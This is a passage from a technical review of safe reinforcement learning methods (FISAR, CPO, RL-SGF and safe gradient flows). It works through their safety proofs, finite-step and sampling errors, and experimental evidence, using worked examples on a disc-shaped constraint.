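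The problem arises because ∇J is the steepest direction under Euclidean distance, but the formula projects it under the metric defined by Q. Projecting Q⁻¹∇J, the steepest direction under that metric, would fix this. In the example, this projection also gives a zero update.

### Can a projected gradient lower the reward?

Sun and colleagues also doubt that projecting the gradient works, but for a more general reason. They argue that the projected gradient may point in a direction that lowers the reward, so standard optimisers would fail to improve the policy. They therefore argue for training a neural network to choose the updates. However, the Euclidean projection cannot give a direction that lowers the reward inside the safe parameter set.

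Inside the set every Cᵢ is at most zero, so θ̇ = 0 satisfies every inequality. The permitted velocities form a convex region that contains zero, and the projected gradient is the point of that region closest to ∇J. Seen from the closest point, the direction to ∇J and the direction to any other point of the region are at least 90 degrees apart. Applied to the point zero, this gives (∇J − θ̇) · (0 − θ̇) ≤ 0, or

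∇J · θ̇ ≥ ‖θ̇‖².

The left-hand side is the rate at which the reward rises, so the reward rises whenever the parameters move. At θ = (0.9, 0) on the disc, the rate is 1.106 and ‖θ̇‖² is 1.011. Allibhoy and Cortés prove the same result for any number of constraints.

Outside the set, a zero update violates the inequality, and the reward can fall. At θ = (1.2, 0), the inequality requires θ̇₁ ≤ −0.183. If ∇J = (1, 0), the projection gives (−0.183, 0), and the reward falls at a rate of 0.183. Every other permitted velocity reduces the reward at least as fast, so a learned optimiser could not avoid this fall either. If ∇J = (1, 1), as in the table, the reward instead rises at a rate of 0.817 while the parameters return to the disc.

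So the objection holds for a policy that is already unsafe, where the loss may be unavoidable, and for the special metric, where it comes from FISAR's own formula. Sun and colleagues say their results will show that standard optimisers fail with the projected gradient, but their experiments don't include that comparison.

### The learned optimiser

A learned optimiser might still do better over many updates, since a temporary loss of reward can lead to a better policy. Sun and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM) as the optimiser, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each update, the LSTM receives ∇J(θₖ) and outputs a proposed velocity. The closed-form projection turns this into a permitted velocity θ̇ₖ, and the policy parameters move by βθ̇ₖ.

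The LSTM has to be trained too, and its training examples are whole stretches of policy training. Each stretch starts from a random policy and lasts 120 updates. The LSTM's weights then change in the direction that increases a weighted sum of J(θₖ) over the stretch. To avoid computing second derivatives, Sun and colleagues ignore the effect that the LSTM's weights have on later values of ∇J. (Their printed algorithm draws a new random policy at every single update, which is presumably a slip, because no progress could then accumulate.)

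The safety argument holds even if the LSTM is untrained, because the projection comes last and ensures that every update is permitted. But training the LSTM runs many random policies through their unsafe early stages, so in practice it should be done in a simulator. The paper does not report how many episodes this training took.

Sun and colleagues give no comparable argument for the reward and prove nothing about where training with the LSTM ends up. They claim in the abstract that the reward rises monotonically, but this conflicts with their explanation that the LSTM may temporarily lower the reward.

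Later work suggests that the LSTM is unnecessary. Allibhoy and Cortés use the same inequality with the plain Euclidean projection. They prove that, in continuous time, training that starts in the safe set near an isolated local optimum converges to that optimum. They also trace the approach to K. Tanabe, who published a version for equality constraints in 1980. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on their result and computes each update from a formula, without a learned optimiser. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) also projects each gradient update. It constructs the permitted region from trial runs and smoothness bounds, so it does not need the gradient of the constraint.

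### Constrained Policy Optimization

A linear constraint on the update was not new in 2020. Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, had one three years earlier. In the practical version, Achiam and colleagues choose the next parameters to maximise a linear estimate of the reward, subject to

C(θₖ) + ∇C(θₖ) · (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) ≤ 0

and to a trust region, which limits how much the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones. Substituting θₖ₊₁ − θₖ = βθ̇ and dividing by β gives ∇C · θ̇ ≤ −C/β. That is FISAR's inequality with α = 1/β, so the two constraints coincide when αβ = 1.

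In FISAR's navigation experiment, αβ was 0.02. By the linear estimate, a safe policy may therefore use up to 2% of its remaining margin in one update, whereas under CPO it may use the whole margin. An unsafe policy has to remove 2% of its violation under FISAR and all of it under CPO. CPO can therefore reach the limit or return to it much faster, but it relies more on the linear estimate. From (0.9, 0) on the disc, CPO's constraint permits a step of 0.106 straight towards the edge, which ends just outside it at (1.006, 0). With αβ = 0.02, a step in the same direction can be at most 0.002.

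The trust region keeps the linear estimates reasonably accurate, but a badly unsafe policy may need a longer step than the region permits to satisfy the safety constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step within the region that lowers the cost most. At (1.2, 0) on the disc, the linear constraint requires an inward step of 0.183 to remove the violation. If the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1, CPO moves straight inward to (1.1, 0). FISAR with αβ = 0.02 requires an inward movement of only about 0.004 and can use the rest of the update to raise the reward, but the policy stays unsafe for longer.

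Sun and colleagues object that, with methods of this type, nobody knows how fast a violation disappears, the problem at each update may have no solution, and each update needs a solver. The last objection does not apply to CPO with one constraint, for which Achiam and colleagues give an exact formula.

Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound for a single update that solves the trust-region problem exactly. The expected cost can exceed its limit by at most

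√(2ρ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ρ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. For ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 1,400ε, which is too loose to be of much practical use. They derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit, but expect its steps to be too small in practice.

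The practical algorithm therefore has two safeguards that FISAR lacks. A line search shortens each proposed step until sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. Achiam and colleagues also add a margin to the cost, which is a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. In their experiments, this margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

Belouadah and colleagues use an explicit setting for the fraction of the violation that each update should remove. They aim for 85% in locomotion tasks and 30% in navigation tasks, compared with 2% in FISAR. But their correction is a penalty that starts only after a violation has begun, so it does not make the safe parameter set forward invariant.

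### What the experiments measured

Sun and colleagues ran two experiments. The first involved no robot, only the numerical problem of minimising ‖Wx − y‖² subject to (x − x₀)ᵀM(x − x₀) ≤ r. The matrix M may have negative eigenvalues, in which case the permitted region is not convex. The constraint violation converged to zero, and the objective was comparable to that achieved by the standard optimisers Adam, RMS and stochastic gradient descent. Those optimisers ignored the constraint, so their results only indicate what size of objective to expect. A comparison with the plain projected gradient under the same inequality, or with any established method for constrained problems, would have been more informative.

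In the second experiment, a point moves in a plane towards a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The policy controls the point's acceleration, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the goal. Each step inside an obstacle has a cost between 0.5 and 2.5, which increases towards the centre, and steps outside the obstacles have zero cost. The policy is a neural network with a hidden size of 16, whereas Achiam and colleagues had trained networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on simulated robots with up to 102 state variables.

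The experiments compared FISAR with three baselines: proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without safety constraints; PPO-Lagrangian, its Lagrangian version; and CPO. On average over five training runs with different random seeds, PPO earned the highest reward but violated the constraints heavily. PPO-Lagrangian still violated them at the end. FISAR's cost fell almost monotonically to its limit, while CPO's was much noisier. FISAR earned a reward similar to that of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

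These results support the claim that FISAR removes violations smoothly. Both experiments show a violation shrinking, so they test the exponential decay but not forward invariance, the property in the method's name. Testing forward invariance would require starting from a safe policy and checking every later one. The word "almost" matters for this property. In the ideal theory a violation never grows, so any increase must come from finite steps or sampling error, and the same kind of increase on the boundary would make a safe policy unsafe.

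The experiments also cannot show how much of FISAR's greater smoothness came from the LSTM and how much from the small value of αβ. FISAR's settings required only a 2% reduction in the violation per update, while each CPO update was meant to remove the whole violation. A gentler target would probably have made CPO smoother too. Sun and colleagues reject a smaller trust region for CPO because it would slow learning, but they report no run with one. They also don't vary α or replace the LSTM with the plain projected gradient.

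Belouadah and colleagues have since compared their method with eleven others, but not with FISAR. They used nine simulated tasks, a cost limit of 25 and, again, five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit on five tasks. CPO finished above it on at least four, including a navigation task called CarButton, where its cost was 33.3.

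## Keeping the guarantee when updates are finite steps

The linearised update constraint keeps the policy parameters inside the safe parameter set if they move continuously. But training moves them in finite steps, and where the set's boundary curves, a step in a permitted direction can end outside the set. Adding a quadratic term to the constraint prevents this, provided that the steps are short enough for the curvature of C.

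### A permitted direction that leads outside

In the disc example, C = ‖θ‖² − 1 and ∇J = (1, 1). At the boundary point θ = (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 1), which is tangent to the boundary. A step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), where C = 0.01. A step of length β gives C = β², so shorter steps shrink the violation but never remove it. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2025) uses the same disc to show that the linear constraint can fail at every positive step size because it ignores curvature.

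Later updates don't return the policy to the safe set. While the constraint is binding, each update on the disc changes C to exactly (1 − αβ)C + β²‖θ̇‖². The barrier inequality removes a fraction αβ of the violation, and the curvature adds β²‖θ̇‖². With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the violation grows to 0.026 over six updates and then shrinks towards zero, but every policy after the first is unsafe.

Starting inside the disc and shortening any step that would leave it can also fail, because training can stall before it reaches a good policy. At C = −0.0001, a step along the tangent can be at most 0.01 long, and this limit falls to zero at the boundary.

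If the safe set were the outside of the disc, a tangent step would stay in it. But nobody knows which way the boundary of C curves for a neural-network policy, so a guarantee has to cover the case where a tangent step leaves C.

### The safe gradient flow

Allibhoy and Cortés named the continuous-time version of the projected gradient the safe gradient flow. They derive it by treating optimisation as a control problem. For one constraint, the system to control is

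θ̇ = ∇J(θ) − u∇C(θ),

and its input is the number u ≥ 0. The controller chooses the smallest u for which ∇C · θ̇ ≤ −αC. This is the factor that multiplies ∇C in the projection formula. At the disc's optimum, (0.71, 0.71), it equals the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, 0.71, so u acts as a running estimate of the multiplier.

Allibhoy and Cortés also derive the flow as a continuous approximation of the projected gradient flow, which is its limit as α goes to infinity. Unlike that limit, the flow is also defined in a region around the safe set. Both derivations are in continuous time, so neither applies to the finite step from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1).

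### Adding a quadratic term

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* repairs the update in an algorithm called RL-SGF (reinforcement learning-based safe gradient flow). The next parameters y are the point closest to the ordinary gradient step θ + h∇J(θ) that satisfies

αhC(θ) + ∇C(θ) · (y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0.

Here h is the step size. Without the last term, this is the linearised constraint for a step of size h. The last term grows with the square of the distance moved, as does the error of a linear estimate.

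The proof that y is safe needs four assumptions. The current policy is safe, so C(θ) ≤ 0. The gradient ∇C has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The step size satisfies h ≤ 1/L and h ≤ 1/α. Finally, the algorithm knows C(θ) and ∇C(θ) exactly. Then:

1. C(y) ≤ C(θ) + ∇C(θ) · (y − θ) + (L/2)‖y − θ‖². On the way from θ to y, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance covered so far. Adding up the effect over the whole path gives the factor of one half.
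2. C(y) ≤ C(θ) + ∇C(θ) · (y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2h), because L ≤ 1/h.
3. C(y) ≤ C(θ) − αhC(θ) = (1 − αh)C(θ), because the update constraint limits the last two terms of line 2 to −αhC(θ).
4. C(y) ≤ 0, because 1 − αh is not negative and C(θ) is not positive.

A safe policy always has a permitted update, because leaving it unchanged (y = θ) satisfies the constraint. After k updates, C(θₖ) ≤ (1 − αh)ᵏC(θ₀), the discrete counterpart of the exponential bound for continuous training. One update can therefore use up at most a fraction αh of the remaining margin.

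If ∇J also has a Lipschitz constant and h is at most the inverse of that constant, the reward can't fall either. The permitted region is convex and contains θ, so the argument from the previous section gives ∇J · (y − θ) ≥ ‖y − θ‖²/h. Curvature can reduce this first-order gain by at most ‖y − θ‖²/(2h), so the reward rises by at least ‖y − θ‖²/(2h).

### The Lipschitz condition belongs on the gradient

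The lemma in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* is false as stated. It requires C itself to be Lipschitz, which limits how steep C is but not how sharply it bends.

Let C(θ) = |θ − 0.1| − 0.1 for a single parameter θ, with the corner rounded off over a width of 0.02. The slope never exceeds 1 in size, so C has Lipschitz constant 1. At θ = 0, C is zero and its slope is −1. With α = 1, h = 0.5 and a reward of slope 1, the ordinary gradient step from θ = 0 leads to y = 0.5. The update constraint evaluates to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so it permits the step, even though C(0.5) = 0.3 violates the safety condition C ≤ 0.

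The slope changes from −1 to 1 over a width of 0.02, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant is 100 and the proof requires h ≤ 0.01. The longer paper by Mestres and colleagues on off-policy learning correctly states the condition for ∇C.

### From a half-space to a ball

Completing the square in the update constraint gives

‖y − (θ − h∇C)‖² ≤ h²(‖∇C‖² − 2αC).

The permitted points form a ball centred at θ − h∇C, the point a gradient descent step on the cost would reach. The proof above shows that if θ is safe, h ≤ 1/L and h ≤ 1/α, the whole ball lies inside the safe parameter set.

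At (1, 0) on the disc, with h = 0.1 and α = 1, the ball is centred at (0.8, 0) and has a radius of 0.2. It touches the disc's edge from inside at (1, 0), so every permitted move leads inward. The table compares one update under each constraint.

| Current θ | Next θ, linear constraint | C there | Next θ, ball | C there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.575, 0.1) | −0.659 | (0.541, 0.071) | −0.702 |
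| (0.9, 0) | (0.911, 0.1) | −0.161 | (0.899, 0.064) | −0.187 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 0.010 | (0.990, 0.063) | −0.016 |

The ball shortens the update at every point in the table, including (0.5, 0), where the linear update would not leave the disc.

For the disc, L = 2. With h = 1/2 and α = 2, the largest values the proof allows together, the ball is the entire disc whatever the current θ, but only because C is exactly quadratic. With h = 1, twice the limit, the ball extends beyond the disc. The update from (1, 0) with α = 1 then ends at about (0.90, 0.63), where C = 0.21.

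*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls its update a special case of the moving balls method, which Auslender, Shefi and Teboulle published in 2010, but the two constraints are identical only when αh = 1. A smaller αh reduces the ball's radius without moving its centre, so the update approaches the boundary more gradually.

When the cost counts violations and the limit is zero, the linear constraint permits any update from a safe policy. With the ball, however, θ never changes, because C and ∇C are both zero at such a policy and the ball's radius is therefore zero. The policy stays safe but cannot improve, even if θ is not a KKT point. The paper's claim that its updates stop only at KKT points therefore also requires a constraint qualification, which rules out such cases.

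### The update as an adaptive multiplier

With one constraint, the update needs no solver. If the ordinary gradient step lands inside the ball, training takes it. Otherwise y is the point where the line from the ball's centre to the gradient step crosses the surface. The paper computes it from the roots of a quadratic, which simplifies to

u = max(0, ‖∇J + ∇C‖/√(‖∇C‖² − 2αC) − 1),

y = θ + (h/(1 + u))(∇J − u∇C).

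When u is positive, 1 + u equals the distance from the ball's centre to the gradient step, divided by the radius. At (1, 0) on the disc, u = √10/2 − 1 ≈ 0.58. The expression under the square root is never negative for a safe policy, but it may be for a badly unsafe one, and then no permitted update exists.

The formula has the same form as the primal-dual step θ + η(∇J − λ∇C). Primal-dual methods are Lagrangian methods that update the policy and the weight λ in turn. As with the projected gradient, the weight u has no lag. RL-SGF also shortens the step to h/(1 + u), whereas a primal-dual method keeps η fixed.

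### The robust safe gradient flow

The off-policy paper by Mestres and colleagues puts the quadratic term into the continuous-time rule. In their robust safe gradient flow, θ̇ is the velocity closest to ∇J(θ) that satisfies

αCⱼ(θ) + ∇Cⱼ(θ) · θ̇ + (κ(θ)/2)‖θ̇‖² ≤ 0

for every constraint Cⱼ, where κ is a positive function that the designer chooses. Setting κ = 0 gives the safe gradient flow. With κ = 1, a step of size h along the robust flow is exactly the RL-SGF update.

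On the boundary, where Cⱼ = 0, the inequality requires ∇Cⱼ · θ̇ ≤ −(κ/2)‖θ̇‖². The parameters therefore move strictly inward whenever they move, so the set is forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem. Inside the set, the reward rises at a rate of at least ‖θ̇‖², so training can't cycle. If the parameters stay bounded, they approach the points where θ̇ = 0, which are the KKT points.

Each result has its own assumptions:

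| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The safe parameter set is forward invariant under the flow | J, every Cⱼ and κ are twice continuously differentiable; at each safe θ, some direction lowers every constraint that is at its limit; a constant-rank condition |
| θ̇ = 0 exactly at the KKT points | A permitted velocity exists, and the condition on directions holds at that θ |
| Training that starts safe converges to the set of KKT points | The assumptions for forward invariance, and θ stays bounded |
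| Training that starts unsafe also converges to that set | In addition, at each unsafe θ some velocity satisfies all the inequalities strictly, and the constant-rank condition holds |
| A finite step from a safe policy ends at a safe policy | Each ∇Cⱼ has a Lipschitz constant Lⱼ; h ≤ 1/α and h ≤ κ/Lⱼ; exact values and gradients |

Mestres and colleagues keep θ bounded by adding the constraint ‖θ‖² ≤ R, where the designer chooses R. None of these results guarantees the best safe policy, because a KKT point may be only a local optimum or not an optimum at all.

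The constant-rank condition requires the inequalities that hold with equality at the chosen velocity to keep the same number of linearly independent gradients nearby. This makes the velocity locally Lipschitz in θ, so each starting point has a single trajectory. Mestres and colleagues prove that the constant-rank condition follows from the condition on directions when there is one constraint. Wang and Fazlyab object that it can fail with several constraints, no matter how regular the original problem is.

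Their own flow, which differs only in notation when κ is constant, drops the constant-rank condition and allows several trajectories to start at the same point. They still cite Nagumo's theorem for safety, but without a Lipschitz condition it guarantees only that one of those trajectories stays safe. Their conclusion is still right because the flow's velocity satisfies Ċ ≤ −αC throughout a neighbourhood of the safe set, so the exponential bound covers every trajectory.

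The finite-step guarantee needs neither the constant-rank condition nor the condition on directions. Changing κ can't remove the dependence on L. Doubling κ doubles the permitted h but also tightens the limit on the velocity. At h = κ/L, the region that one update can reach depends only on L and αh.

### Why L is hard to know

L belongs to the task and the policy, and the designer can't set it directly. Mestres and colleagues derive an upper bound from three constants: B, the largest cost of a single time step; G, the largest length of ∇ log π for a single action; and M, the Lipschitz constant of that gradient. The printed formula leaves out a factor that a preceding line of the proof contains. With the factor restored, the bound for long episodes is

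L ≤ BM/(1 − γ)² + BG²(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)³.

Even if all three constants equal 1, the bound on L is 2 million at γ = 0.99, so the safe step size is 5 × 10⁻⁷. With the same constants, the bound is about 45,000 for episodes as short as those in their navigation experiment, which had about 50 steps and γ = 0.98. That experiment used h = 0.1 and κ = 1, and the proof covers those settings only if L is at most 10. The true L may be far below the bound, but their list of settings doesn't include it.

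For a deep network, G and M may not exist. Suppose the average action is w₂w₁s, the output of a network with two layers and one weight in each. Its derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂s, which grows without limit as w₂ grows. Limiting the size of the weights gives a finite bound, but the bound grows quickly with the number of layers. Networks built from ReLU units, which switch abruptly between two slopes, don't have a Lipschitz gradient. In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues avoid these difficulties by using a simpler policy, a sum of fixed bump-shaped functions whose weights pass through a bounded function.

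L is hard to estimate reliably. Comparing ∇C at two policies gives only a lower bound on L, since ∇C may change faster elsewhere. The gradients also come from sampled episodes, and dividing by a small distance between the policies magnifies their sampling error. Overestimating L slows training, but underestimating it invalidates the proof.

### Searching for the step size

Wang and Fazlyab need L to be finite, but they don't need to know its value. They compute a direction from a constraint with a quadratic term w‖θ̇‖², then try a full step and shorten it until the new point satisfies every constraint and improves the objective enough. They prove that every step size up to the smallest of 1/α, 2w/L and a similar limit for the objective passes this test. Without the quadratic term, the constraint would be linear and the search at (1, 0) on the disc would never end.

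The search requires the exact value of C at each trial point. In trajectory planning, where Wang and Fazlyab test their method, a computer can calculate it from a model. In reinforcement learning, measuring C for a trial policy means running that policy, which the search may then reject as unsafe. This is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real robot it could cause the unsafe behavior that the search is meant to prevent.

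Sharifi, Wang and Fazlyab (2026), in *Anytime-Feasible Gradient Descent for Constrained Optimization Under Gradient Uncertainty*, extend the method to inexact gradients. If the estimate of ∇C is off by up to ε in any direction, the true rate of change of C can exceed the predicted rate by at most ε‖θ̇‖, so they add that amount to the constraint. They prove that every iterate stays strictly inside the set and that the accepted step sizes don't shrink to zero. In a simulated vehicle task with gradient noise, the earlier method's search could fail to terminate when the iterate was near the boundary, while the new method stayed feasible.

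The proof still requires exact values of C, a known ε and a start strictly inside the set. The margin also means that the constraint permits no movement on the boundary when the norm of the estimated gradient is at most ε.

### Momentum and Adam

The finite-step proof covers only the point y that the projection returns. Deep-learning software usually passes a gradient to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the change in each parameter separately. If Adam receives the projected direction, the parameters it produces may lie outside the ball.

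Suppose ∇J = (1, 0) and training has reached (0.8, 0.6) on the edge of the disc. With h = 0.1 and α = 1, the ball update moves the parameters by (0.022, −0.036), to a point where C = −0.007. Adam's first step keeps only the signs of this update and moves each parameter by almost exactly the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, it leads to (0.81, 0.59), where C = 0.004. Any other positive learning rate would also lead out of the disc, because the direction (1, −1) points outward at (0.8, 0.6).

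Momentum causes a similar problem because it adds part of the previous updates to the current one. Those updates were safe for earlier parameters, but the sum may fall outside the current ball.

Shortening the final update preserves safety. The ball is convex and contains θ, so every point between θ and y is safe. In their cart-pole experiment, Mestres and colleagues reduce the step size in this way whenever the velocity is large.

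The proof also covers momentum and Adam if they are applied before the projection. Its four lines never use ∇J, so the algorithm can project any proposed step onto the ball. Safety still holds, but the guarantee that the reward never falls no longer does, because it depends on projecting the gradient step itself.

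## Estimating the safety constraint from sampled episodes

The proof for finite steps requires exact values of C(θ) and ∇C(θ). With estimates from sampled episodes, an update that looks permitted can still lead to an unsafe policy. RL-SGF includes a formula for the number of episodes needed to keep this risk below a chosen level. For RL-SGF's navigation experiment, the formula requires thousands of times more episodes than the experiment used.

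### The estimates and their errors

Before each update, RL-SGF runs the current policy for N independent episodes. Its estimate Ĉ is the average of their total discounted costs, with the limit already subtracted. The gradient estimate is the average over the same episodes of

Σ γᵗ ∇ log π(uₜ | sₜ) · Dₜ,

where Dₜ is the discounted cost from step t to the end of the episode. Each action is therefore weighted only by the cost that came after it, since it cannot have affected earlier costs. One may also subtract from Dₜ a baseline that depends only on the state, which can reduce the noise without changing the average.

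Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over many batches. The error in a single batch is limited by Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a cap on what one episode can contribute. If no time step costs more than B in absolute value, no episode of T + 1 steps costs more than σ = B(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ), and

P( |Ĉ − C| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−Nε²/(2σ²)).

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* omits the factor 2 in front of the exponential, and the later off-policy paper by Mestres and colleagues restores it. Without the factor, the inequality bounds the error in only one direction. This is enough for the value of C, because only underestimating the cost is dangerous.

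The gradient has d components, one for each policy parameter. To keep the whole error vector shorter than ε, the proof keeps each component's error below ε/√d. With σ′ as the cap on one episode's contribution to any component, the probability of success is at least

1 − 2d exp(−Nε²/(2dσ′²)).

### How many episodes make the next policy safe

The finite-step proof still works with estimates if it carries their errors along. Suppose Ĉ and the estimated gradient are each off by at most ε, and y is the next set of parameters. Then

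C(y) ≤ (1 − αh)Ĉ − ½(1/h − L)‖y − θ‖² + ε(1 + ‖y − θ‖).

If the policy looks safe and h is below 1/α and 1/L, the first two terms are zero or negative. They outweigh the error term as long as ε is no larger than the margin

m = [ (1 − αh)|Ĉ| + ½(1/h − L)‖y − θ‖² ] / (1 + ‖y − θ‖).

Part of this margin is the unused cost budget. The rest comes from the quadratic term in the update constraint, which is stricter than the curvature of C requires when h is below 1/L.

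Proposition 5 of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if N exceeds both 2σ² log(1/δ)/m² and 2dσ′² log(d/δ)/m². Each of the two estimates accounts for one δ. A similar result holds when Ĉ is slightly above zero, provided that the quadratic term outweighs the violation.

The required N grows as 1/m², and m shrinks as training approaches the limit. The table shows this for the disc example from the previous sections, with h = 0.1, α = 1 and L = 2. Here m is computed from the exact values of C and its gradient.

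| Current θ | C | Length of the update | Margin m | Episodes needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.082 | 0.65 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0) | −0.19 | 0.064 | 0.18 | 14 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.064 | 0.015 | 1,800 |
| (0.766, 0.643) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 10 million |

The last point lies on the boundary, five degrees from the optimum. On the boundary the cost budget is used up, so the margin m is roughly proportional to the square of the update's length, and the required number of episodes N is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of that length. Halving the length therefore multiplies N by about 16. At the optimum the update has length zero, so the margin is also zero and no finite number of episodes is enough.

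The paper recommends computing the estimates, checking whether N was large enough and collecting more episodes if it was not. It argues that this loop always ends because the required N stays finite as the estimates improve. This argument fails at a KKT point on the boundary, and training moves toward such a point whenever safety and reward conflict.

One solution is to stop short of the boundary. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) follows the estimated gradient of a log barrier, written here as J(θ) + η log(−C(θ)) with a small positive η. The logarithm falls without limit as C rises towards zero, so its gradient pushes the policy away from the boundary. Training settles where ∇J = (η/|C|)∇C. The ratio η/|C| acts as the Lagrange multiplier λ, so the policy leaves η/λ of its budget unused and the required number of episodes stays finite. Keeping this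 margin sacrifices some reward. The step size also needs careful tuning because a step that is too long can jump over the barrier. The paper names this tuning as the main challenge.

### 950,000 episodes for one update

In RL-SGF's navigation experiment, T = 50, γ = 0.98 and no step costs more than 1, so σ = (1 − 0.98⁵¹)/0.02 ≈ 32.16. For a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the estimate of C alone needs

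N = 2 · 32.16² · ln(100)/0.1² ≈ 950,000

episodes per update. The two-sided inequality raises this to about 1.1 million. The experiment used 100.

Using the true range of episode totals easily closes some of the gap. Costs in this experiment lie between −0.01 and 0.99, so the totals span only half the range the bound allows for, and N falls by a factor of four, to about 240,000. But a margin of 0.1 was already generous, because the cost per step is at least −0.01 and C therefore can't fall below −0.32.

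Estimating the gradient requires far more episodes. The policy has 800 parameters, and if no component of ∇ log π exceeds 1 for a single action, σ′ is about 698. Meeting the condition on the gradient at the same margin and δ then takes nearly 900 billion episodes.

For 100 episodes, the bound guarantees only that the error in Ĉ is at most 9.8, which is 30 times the largest budget any policy could have left. So the theorem does not explain why the experiment went well.

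A better explanation is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for episode costs that swing between the two extremes, and the costs here vary less than that. If a policy spends a single step inside an obstacle in 1% of episodes and otherwise has nearly constant cost, its episode cost has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the average over 100 episodes is typically off by about 0.01. The paper also describes its bounds as probably conservative for this environment.

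### Looking at the data before deciding how much to collect

The loop in Proposition 5 also has a statistical problem. Stephan Bongers of the Dutch research institute CWI warns that guarantees for a sample size fixed in advance generally no longer hold when the analyst may start and stop collecting data at will. RL-SGF's loop is similar because it stops collecting data once the check succeeds.

The check also uses a margin, m, computed from the same episodes as the estimates. If a batch happens to contain too few collisions, Ĉ is too low and m is too high, which makes an unsafe update more likely to pass. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a tolerance chosen before the episodes are sampled, but m is computed from them.

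To repair the argument, the algorithm fixes a tolerance ε and the matching N before collecting any episodes. It then accepts the update only if m is at least ε, and otherwise keeps the old policy. The probability that either estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2δ regardless of m, so the argument holds. An algorithm that makes several attempts can allow error probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on at successive checks, which together never exceed δ. In both versions, training stops making progress near the boundary.

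### A guarantee for the whole run

Proposition 5 covers one update, and the experiment made 1,500. The union bound adds up the risks of the separate updates, which bounds the risk for the whole run by 1,500 · 2δ = 3,000δ. At δ = 0.01 this bound is 30, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For 99% confidence that every policy in the run is safe, δ has to be 0.01/3,000, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶.

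For q constraints and K updates, Mestres and colleagues give the confidence as 1 − 2qKδ. Keeping this confidence high over many updates requires a small δ, but N grows slowly as δ shrinks because it depends only on the logarithm of δ. At a margin of 0.1, the requirement for the value of C rises from 950,000 to 2.6 million episodes per update. The whole run then needs 3.9 billion episodes, compared with 150,000 in the experiment. At five seconds per episode, a robot would take about 620 years to complete them.

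Convergence also requires more data than the experiments used. Mestres and colleagues prove that their off-policy version converges to the set of KKT points with probability 1, under the regularity conditions of the previous section. The step sizes must shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, as they do when the step size at update k is 1/k. The errors in the update must also shrink to zero, which generally requires ever larger batches, but their experiments use a fixed number of episodes per update.

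### What the navigation experiments measured

The RL-SGF experiments take place in a 10-by-10-unit square with five obstacles and a target at (8, 8). The reward at each step is the negative distance to the target, with a minimum of −10. The paper tests two kinds of robot. The single integrator moves in whatever direction the policy chooses. The differential-drive robot can only drive forward and turn by a few degrees per step, so it has to plan its approach.

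The single integrator starts from a safe policy that pushes it away from nearby obstacles, and trains for 1,500 updates with 100 episodes each. The only safe policy that was easy to construct for the differential-drive robot was to stand still, so this robot starts from random parameters, which are usually unsafe, and trains for 4,000 updates with 200 episodes each.

The baselines are CPO and a primal-dual method whose initial weight on the safety cost, λ₀, is 0 or 4. The table shows the average return over the last 100 updates and the share of policies during training that counted as safe, both averaged over five random seeds.

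| Algorithm | Return, single integrator | Safe policies | Return, differential drive | Safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ₀ = 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, λ₀ = 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

The primal-dual method does not constrain each update. When λ₀ = 0, the safety term has no weight at first, and in the results the policy parameters leave the safe set even when they start inside it.

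The difference in safety between RL-SGF and CPO is tiny. Five runs of 1,500 updates each produce 7,500 policies, of which about 3 counted as unsafe under RL-SGF and about 9 under CPO. For the differential-drive robot, the counts are about 34 and 56 out of 20,000, including the unsafe policies at the start. RL-SGF's clear advantage is its return on the harder robot, which is −48, compared with −60 or worse for all the other methods.

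The baselines might have performed better with other settings. The primal-dual method used a step size of 0.001, while RL-SGF used 0.5 and 0.1. CPO's trust region was a ball in parameter space instead of its usual limit on how much the action probabilities change. The paper doesn't report tuning either baseline.

"Safe" is also a weak word here, because a policy counted as safe if its estimated cost was at most zero, and because the constraint itself permits collisions. A step inside an obstacle has a cost of 0.99 and a step outside has a cost of at least −0.01, so 50 steps outside can offset half a step inside. For γ close to 1, *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the resulting guarantee as a probability above 1 − 0.01 · 50, or one half, that an episode is collision-free. The differential-drive experiment used 0.05 in place of 0.01, which makes the bound negative, so the constraint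 there guarantees nothing about the probability of a collision.

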